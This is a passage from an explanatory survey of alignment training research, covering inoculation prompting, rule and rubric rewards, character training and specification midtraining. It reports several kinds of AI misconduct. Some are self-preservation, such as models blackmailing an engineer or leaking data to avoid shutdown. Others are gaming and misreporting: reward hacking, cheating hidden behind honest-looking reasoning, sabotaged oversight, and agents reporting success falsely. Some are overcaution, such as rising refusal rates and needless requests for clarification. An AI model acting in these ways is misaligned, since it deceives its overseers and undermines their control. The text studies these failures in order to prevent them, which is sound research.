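Wang and colleagues saw misbehaviour spread more narrowly when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people, made things up and sabotaged oversight more often than before. The toxic persona feature was also more active.

The persona account can explain these mixed results. A programmer who games a badly written test may be lazy, or may just think that passing the test is the task, whereas someone who gives dangerous medical advice is harder to excuse. Training on cheating should then push a model less towards a malicious character than training on dangerous advice does. The model might also have learned to pursue reward in general, which is a different disposition from malice. But because the account can explain both strong and weak spread, it predicts very little without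 independent evidence about which characters a model associates with cheating.

In these experiments, Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. They also found less misalignment in these models than in those trained without the penalty, which reasoned openly about cheating. The team suspects that the penalised models had memorised the trick without reasoning about what it meant. A developer who relied on the written reasoning to detect cheating would have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

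### Inoculation prompting

If educational framing can stop insecure code from causing misalignment, developers might use the same idea deliberately. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. For example, a developer who suspects that some programming tests have loopholes could tell the model during training that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, so that cheating counts as following instructions.

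Nevan Wichers and his colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning. Models instructed to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave once the instructions were removed. Prompts that were better at eliciting the behaviour before training also protected better against it. MacDiarmid's team found that a similar instruction reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

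Part of the benefit may come from the model having less to learn. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks by default and on 90% when the prompt asks it to. Training it to cheat on 99% of tasks has to increase the log-odds of cheating by 6.8 without the request, but by only 2.4 with it. If the whole change carried over to prompts without the request, cheating there would rise to 99% in the first case and 55% in the second, which is lower but still far above the original 10%. For the method to do better, the model must also learn to associate cheating with the request, or at least not learn that it is the kind of assistant that cheats against its users' wishes.

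The opposite framing should make matters worse, but the evidence is mixed. In another version of their experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the ways to cheat in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. The most extreme misconduct was more common than after training on documents alone, but the average misalignment of the worst models was 4.0% to 6.4%, no higher than in the table above. The two versions also differ in how the models learned about the cheating, so the comparison isn't a clean test of framing.

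Inoculation doesn't make the model less able to cheat, and a user who writes something like the training instruction may bring the behaviour back. The model may also misbehave in contexts that only resemble its training, where ordinary tests wouldn't find the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment, cites a paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on this danger, that common interventions can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers". Developers also have to anticipate the bad habit, because an instruction that permits cheating on tests doesn't protect against one they didn't foresee, such as flattery.

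### Reinforcement learning on good conduct

The best evidence that good conduct can spread comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and care about risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, from medicine to creative writing, and criteria for grading the answers. The reinforcement learning used these criteria instead of human preferences.

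In one conversation, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP tour in 50 minutes. This would require updating the firmware while most of the robots are working. The rubric favours a workaround that leaves the firmware alone. If the model suggests an update, it should limit the update to a few robots that are charging, plan how to reverse it and state the remaining risk plainly. Refusing to help would not earn a high score.

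The team trained two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing power, one on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data and the other on that data with 5% replaced by these conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 and the second 0.607.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 independent evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and related conduct. The model trained on good conduct did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 evaluations showed a statistically significant improvement and 3 a significant decline.

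To check whether the 5% of new data helped just by exposing the model to difficult situations, the team trained another model on the same prompts but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came from the reward, not from exposure to difficult situations.

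Some of the gains came from the model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on a set of alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only questions that both models had answered, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. The average gain on the other 13 was only about 0.06, and the gains on deception in the model's written reasoning and on scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) were close to zero.

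The effect also seems to be smaller in realistic use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts derived from real ChatGPT traffic or similar production data. The new model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. A consistent small gain on real prompts may matter more to users than a large one on artificial tests. Such a gain also makes it less likely that the model merely learned to recognise tests and behave well on them.

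The team found no loss of ability. The new model did better on a programming benchmark, scoring 30.5% compared with 23.4%. It isn't obvious why training in honesty and fairness should improve programming, so part of the difference between the two models may have nothing to do with conduct. The published error bars show variation between test questions, but not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

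### Training only on health conversations

The conversations covered so many fields that some of the tests might have resembled them. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment, in which all the conversations about good conduct were about health. They tested the model on matters unrelated to health. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its scores averaged 11.3 points higher across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation.

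| Evaluation (higher is better) | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Test of general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference in the table could easily be due to chance, but the other three were significant. The improvement on impossible coding tasks is striking because a model that has learned to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis has not practised anything like them. The size of that improvement is less certain, because in a separate analysis the model trained in all twelve fields misbehaved on these tasks 47.3% of the time, barely less than the 49.7% for standard training.

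In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the conversations with health and science left out made similar gains on health evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the health result surprised them at first and partly inspired the project. They compare it to the earlier finding by Wang's team that training on bad health advice leads to broad misalignment. Unlike the reward-hacking experiments by MacDiarmid's team, these runs needed no preparatory training on synthetic documents.

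### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

A persona that training has strengthened should be harder to dislodge. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues began each conversation with instructions to give misleading medical guidance. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while that of the model trained on good conduct fell from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half as much. When the instructions instead asked for careful medical guidance, both models improved by about 0.09, so the training had made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer towards good advice.

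All these evaluations tested subjects close to those in the training, so they don't show whether the model would also resist a prompt to sabotage a program, for instance.

The team then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, as Wang and colleagues had done. The table shows how much each score fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Before any reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on good conduct |
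|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model specification | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the second model's other conduct worsened much less. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench a persona more deeply than a few steps of supervised fine-tuning can. They add that this could be dangerous if the persona were bad.

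This comparison is weaker than the others because the first model had not been through any reinforcement learning. The team acknowledges that long training on mathematics and programming might have provided the same protection. A fair test would also give the bad medical advice to the model with standard training.

### A replication with open models

OpenAI didn't release its data or training environments, so other researchers had to build their own. Samyani and Jozdien reported a replication in December (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026). They wrote synthetic conversations, mixed them with public tasks that a program could check, and trained GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA for 100 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers to each, about 51,000 answers in all.

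The main results held up. The model improved on the trained traits in fields outside its training, did better on alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to prompts to play a harmful character. Good conduct can therefore spread without OpenAI's private data or a very large training run.

The results were much weaker with two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that the newer models may already behave so well that there is little left to improve, or that the synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach them anything. If the models had little room to improve, the method may be unnecessary for them. If the data was too weak, developers will need better conversations and rubrics as models improve, and writing those could become the hard part. Conduct may also spread less readily in some models than in others, as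 with reward hacking. GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI, so neither study has yet shown a strong effect in another developer's model.

### How much of a model's conduct depends on one persona

If a single persona governed a model's conduct, a model that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is very weak, though more than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

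A different calculation, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination explained 28.2% of the variance. With so few models, shuffled scores would explain between 15.3% and 20.8%, so the result exceeds chance by roughly 10 percentage points. The team also predicted how the models would rank on an evaluation they had left out, using the other evaluations. The predictions correlated with the true ranking at 0.288, which fell to 0.165 after the team adjusted for each model's general ability.

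Good conduct in these models therefore has a common element, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests. Noise and the small number of models may hide some of the connection. The models also differ in size, age and purpose, so the correlations can't show what would happen if a developer changed one model's persona and nothing else. The training experiments test this more directly, and their effects were much broader than the correlations would suggest.

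The misaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No model's pattern of misconduct matched the effect of any single feature. If personas explain these results, several must be active at once, in proportions that depend on the training data.

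Personas do not easily explain how some traits spread. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting misaligned model generate number sequences. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but supervised fine-tuning on the rest could make another model misaligned. A reader would see nothing malicious in the remaining numbers, so it is hard to see how they could suggest a malicious character.

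Similar effects can occur with ordinary training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied undesirable traits that a version of Google's Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different model write the answers to certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. They considered seven explanations for why filtering so often fails, including persona selection, but still don't know which features of the remaining data produce the traits.

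## Giving the model more than a score

A single score for an answer leaves out the reason behind it. Developers can supply more information so that less depends on pretraining and chance. They can score each passage or quality separately, write out their criteria, or train the model on texts that explain which values they intend and why.

### Rewards for passages and steps

Suppose the policy answers the question about the Great Wall in three sentences. It corrects the mistake, gives the wall's width and then invents a quotation from an astronaut. If the answer as a whole scores well, the policy gradient reinforces every token in it, including the invented quotation. Marking each sentence lets developers replace the single advantage $A$ with an advantage $A_t$ for each position in the answer:

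$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

With marks of +1, +1 and −1, the update reinforces the correction and discourages the quotation.

Zeqiu Wu and colleagues tested more detailed feedback in 2023 on long answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, sentences with factual errors, and missing information, and the team trained a separate reward model for each category. Reinforcement learning with all three reward models produced better answers than with a single overall preference score.

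The same idea applies to steps of reasoning. Also in 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose among 1,860 attempts at each test problem. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

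That experiment selected among finished solutions, so no policy could adapt to the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing R1 and reported in 2025 that they had not worked. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check automatically, and using a learned model to reward them led to reward hacking.

Automatic labels are another weak point. The usual method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Alibaba's Qwen team found in 2025 that reward models trained on such labels generally did worse than those trained on step-by-step judgements from people or a strong model. A model can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the count measures the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

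Marking individual passages helps most with faults confined to one place, such as a false sentence. Tact depends on the whole reply, so marking each sentence for it adds little.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Developers can also score a whole answer several times, once for each quality they care about, and combine the results:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y).$$

Rating accuracy and length separately would answer the earlier question of which one raised the score. Designers can also change the balance between them by adjusting a weight $w_k$, without collecting new labels.

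The ratings have to differ for this to work. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer on five qualities, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings is above 0.9. Two reward models, one trained on each of those ratings, would give mostly the same scores.

Adding scores together can also undo the benefit, as in the invented example about GPT-4o, where high user ratings outweighed a main reward that favoured candour. When Meta trained Llama 2, it used one score at a time instead of adding them. It used the helpfulness score by default, but switched to the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score fell below a threshold, so high helpfulness couldn't offset low safety.

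Some algorithms lose information at a later stage. Suppose GRPO compares two answers on correctness and brevity, each worth one point. The worse answer earns nothing, while the better one earns one point in one group and both points in another. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, so meeting both criteria counts for no more than meeting one. In 2026 a team at Nvidia led by Shih-Yang Liu proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1 and +1 in the first group but −2 and +2 in the second. In their experiments this worked better than ordinary GRPO.

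Separate rewards also differ in how hard they are to obtain. A policy can learn to shorten its answers much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems, so the easy reward may dominate early training. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct is one way to prevent this.

### Rubrics and rules

A quality such as "safety" is still vague, so two graders may understand it differently. Rubrics and rule-based rewards break it into statements that are true or false of an answer.

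OpenAI turned to rules after trouble with human preference data. Some annotators who judged replies about self-harm had favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing this would have meant relabelling the data. In 2024 Tong Mu and colleagues instead wrote short statements about replies, such as that a reply contains an apology or that it judges the user. An AI grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a small linear model weighted these probabilities to produce a score. The researchers added this score to an ordinary reward for helpfulness during training. On a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, their model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety.

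Rules specify which behaviour belongs in which situation, and developers can edit them when their policy changes. Rubrics are more specific, with criteria written for a single prompt. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics in reinforcement learning on medical questions, and the results were more than a quarter better than with a grader that gave each answer one overall mark. Rubric rewards can also change behaviour well beyond the prompts they cover, as they did in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on beneficial traits.

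A rubric can introduce an unintended bias. For its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, Moonshot had a grader penalise answers that opened by praising the user or explained why they were good answers, since both can impress a grader without making the answer more helpful. But the criteria also discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledged that they might favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in reward models that had learned it from comparisons, but with a rubric, anyone can find the cause by reading the criteria.

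### AI feedback guided by written principles

Writing criteria for every prompt takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used general principles and had a model apply them. First, the model criticised its own answers against a principle, rewrote them, and was trained to imitate the rewritten versions with supervised fine-tuning. Then a model judged which of two new answers better fitted a principle picked at random from a list of 16. Those judgements became the preference data for a reward model.

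The judge outputs a probability, so each comparison can record how clear the choice was. Developers can also revise a principle and produce a new dataset without hiring anyone. But the principle affects the policy only through the reward model's score, so all the problems of a single score remain. When Anthropic trained its model for too long, the model began to use stock phrases, for example telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". An explicit principle can also fail, as with the reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* that still favoured sycophancy.

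Lambert's 2026 lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, distinguishes two kinds of document. Anthropic used the principles in its 2022 constitution during training, and the final behaviour was whatever that training produced. OpenAI's model specification describes the intended final behaviour, so outsiders can compare it with what the model does. The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long prose document about what Claude should be like and why, and the company uses it in training.

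### Character training

Character training applies AI feedback to traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Anthropic's Amanda Askell said she wrote descriptions of the traits, some short and some more detailed. The model then generated questions users might ask that were relevant to each trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the description. The process used no human preference data.

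People still chose the traits and judged the results. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the method "relies on human researchers closely checking" how each trait changed the model's behaviour. A researcher can tell whether a model sounds curious, but may not notice that its answers about tax law have also become slightly longer. Public benchmarks seldom cover such changes, and Lambert says the practice was still largely unexplored in public research in mid-2026. Much of the work is routine, such as removing phrases like "Certainly" from training data.

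Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions by hand for 11 personas, including sarcastic, caring and poetic ones. For each persona, they generated pairs of answers and used them to train small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with DPO. They then had each model write about its own character and used those texts for supervised fine-tuning.

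When the researchers told the models to break out of character, those that got their persona from a system prompt did so easily, while the fine-tuned models kept showing their traits. In some respects, the training also changed little besides the persona. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused in one short sentence. The trained versions also refused, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

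Maiya and colleagues found more widespread changes with a broader test. They told models to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, had an AI judge identify the trait in each of 25,000 responses, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the models chose them. After character training, the models had much stronger preferences among the traits. A constitution for one persona probably didn't specify all of those shifts, so someone has to check for unintended ones.

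AI systems may take over part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that devised training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a model has become thoughtful in the way its designers meant.

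### Specifications as training texts

The methods so far all judge or rank answers. Developers can also train a model on documents about the values they want it to have, before it learns to imitate good answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues did this between pretraining and fine-tuning in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). The documents discuss a model specification in the style of ordinary text, and the model learns to predict them as it did its pretraining data. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning at any stage.

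In the clearest demonstration, Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for preferring cheeses such as cream cheese to ones such as Brie. One attributed this to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification, then used supervised fine-tuning to train both on the same conversations about cheese.

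The two models generalised differently from the same conversations. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly, so both stages contributed.

A calculation like the one for personas shows why the documents could decide the outcome. If $D$ is the set of cheese conversations,

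$$\frac{P(\text{affordable}\mid D)}{P(\text{American}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{affordable})}{P(D\mid\text{American})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{affordable})}{P(\text{American})}.$$

Both values explain the conversations equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the conversations provide no evidence for one over the other. The result therefore depends on the second ratio, which reflects how plausible each value was beforehand. The documents change this ratio.

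Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem called agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were simple exchanges with a user, without emails or tools.

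| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of conversation. But this advantage may not last with more training data. After training on the largest set of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misconduct with or without the documents.

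The team used the same method to compare three versions of a specification. The first contained only five rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third added detailed subrules to the same five rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

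### *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic faced the same problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example by threatening to reveal the affair of an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat and almost none involved a model using tools on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In line with this, misconduct was more common when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

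The team compared several remedies, mostly by supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. The team reports that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
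| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of this kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The small gain from the first set of answers is surprising, because the set contained about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. Selecting examples by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because its scores were a poor measure of conduct in such settings.

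To improve the training answers, Kutasov and colleagues generated them with an added instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that weighs its role carefully, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. The model behaved well with or without the instruction, but its answers more often explained which obligations were at stake when the instruction was present. Without it, the model often just ignored the chance to misbehave. This reasoning appeared in the visible answers because the team had switched off the model's private reasoning.

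In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a power grid's security architect works under rules that require human approval before any defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and he asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, says that the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse. The model never has to protect itself or use a tool. Yet training on this data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of imitation tests, using one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

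The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct on such held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

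Much of the benefit depended on a final editing step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unedited data also consisted of advice on dilemmas, so the form of the data can't explain the result.

The advice was closer to the tests than its form suggests. To generate it, Kutasov and colleagues gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The experiment shows that a principle can carry over from conversation to action, but it is weaker evidence that training on one principle improves behaviour governed by another.

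### Constitutional documents and stories

The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. These experiments started from a pretrained model and ended with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. A large set of documents with many stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Misconduct was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens, more than 100 times as much text as the advice data.

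None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests. About 12,000 of them, totalling about 30 million tokens, portrayed AIs with good "mental health", which set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

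Documents taught models the constitution better than conversations containing the same information did. Models that remembered more of it also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned to do more than recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

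To find out which effects of earlier training would survive reinforcement learning, the team prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then on generic data, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The advantage of the documents and of good fine-tuning data lasted throughout, and alignment continued to improve. Reinforcement learning made the models better at recalling the constitution but didn't raise their scores on open-ended questions about their values.

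Reinforcement learning itself worked better with more varied prompts. When the team added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to harmful chat requests, scores on the misconduct tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin, even though the tools were no use for those requests. This fits the explanation that the original safety training had covered too few kinds of situation.

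### Conflicting examples and later training

In Anthropic's experiment, the later rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test without such rewards. OpenAI trained copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs chose either good or bad actions. It then taught the copies to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, but gave them no safety training.

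On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most chat tests, the copy trained on bad examples behaved about as well as the one trained on good examples, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, all three had indistinguishable average scores. The documents described AIs making choices in particular scenarios, and a model may learn less from these than from an explanation of a whole constitution.

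Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) test conflicting lessons more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following the rules of a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was always the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which repeats the cheese result in a much larger model.

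The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% with the same number of contrary examples.

The formula for the cheese experiment predicts this fragility. Ambiguous examples leave the odds set by the documents unchanged, but each contrary example multiplies the odds against the charter. Suppose the documents made a dispatcher who follows the charter a million times more plausible than one who seeks profit, and each contrary example was ten times as likely to come from the profit-seeker. Seven such examples would reverse the odds. Preference data collected from many raters will almost certainly contain more than 2% of examples that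 contradict the specification, though unlike these, they may not all favour the same motive.

Anyone who only talked to the two models would have missed the difference. Both still knew the charter, recited it and said they preferred following rules to making a profit, and they did so at roughly equal rates.

The documents also only partly taught behaviour that the fine-tuning examples left out. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

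Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contrary examples. In a newer Gemma model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by 8 after reinforcement learning in which choosing by the charter and choosing by price earned the same reward. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from single training runs in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods.

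These findings conflict less than they seem to. The documents' influence lasted in Anthropic's models, whose later rewards supported it, and faded in OpenAI's, whose later rewards were unrelated to it. In the trading experiment, a small share of contrary examples reversed it. Explaining the intended values seems to help a model interpret later training, but it doesn't protect those values from later training aimed at something else. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

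### Narrow and excessive generalisation

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

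The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets, found after a long search in which several obvious candidates did poorly. They also found a clear case of narrow learning, in which training on imitation tests improved performance on those tests and little else. Good generalisation was easily lost, since leaving out one round of rewriting raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. A developer who produced similar data with slightly less care would probably have reached Lindsey's conclusion.

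Scoring near zero on three fictional dilemmas is a real improvement, but a model that works for hours on software or network security meets situations unlike any of them, and it has had a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their tests can't rule out harmful conduct in scenarios they haven't thought of.

Training can also generalise too far. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind applied these methods to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations that displayed the intended traits improved the results of all four of their safety evaluations, at least slightly. Training on documents improved most of the results, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. One early dataset was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request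 was unclear. Every example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

The team's explanation is that if every prompt in the data calls for a trait, the model does not learn where the trait is out of place. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped, as did explaining in the specification when not to follow a trait. The team also began using a language model to search each dataset for patterns that no single example would reveal. One search found that more than a fifth of the answers opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that this encouraged the model to accept users' delusions. When they removed those answers and retrained the model, it validated feelings less often but accepted delusions at about the same rate.

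## Which disposition was produced, and how far it can be relied on

A developer can count how often a model admits a mistake or validates a user's feelings, but the count doesn't show why the model does so. Rewards depend only on behaviour, so dispositions that lead to the same answers in training earn the same reward. The difference matters later, in situations where they lead to different answers.

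### Three dispositions behind one behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to report its results honestly. In every training task, a grader rewards the agent's report if it matches the test log. By the end of training, the agent reports failure whenever tests fail.

The agent may hold the intended value of not misleading the people it works for. It may instead be a reward-seeker, which writes whatever it expects the grader to reward. Or it may have only habits, such as copying the number of failed tests from the log into the report. The training record would be perfect in each case, but the agent's later behaviour could differ.

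| Situation | Intended value | Reward-seeking | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task with failed tests and an accurate grader | Admits failure | Admits failure | Admits failure |
| Data transfer that lost some records, with no tests or log | Admits the loss | Depends on whether it expects a check | Probably reports success |
| Failed tests, and the agent learns that the grader only looks for the word "done" | Admits failure | Reports success | Admits failure |

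More training tasks like the original ones would not show which disposition the agent has. The developer needs situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. Similarly, preference data in which accurate answers are always longer can't show whether a model has learned to favour accuracy or length. But adding such situations to training helps only if the grader judges them correctly. In the last row the grader is wrong, so training on that task would reward the false report.

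### Turner's argument about reward

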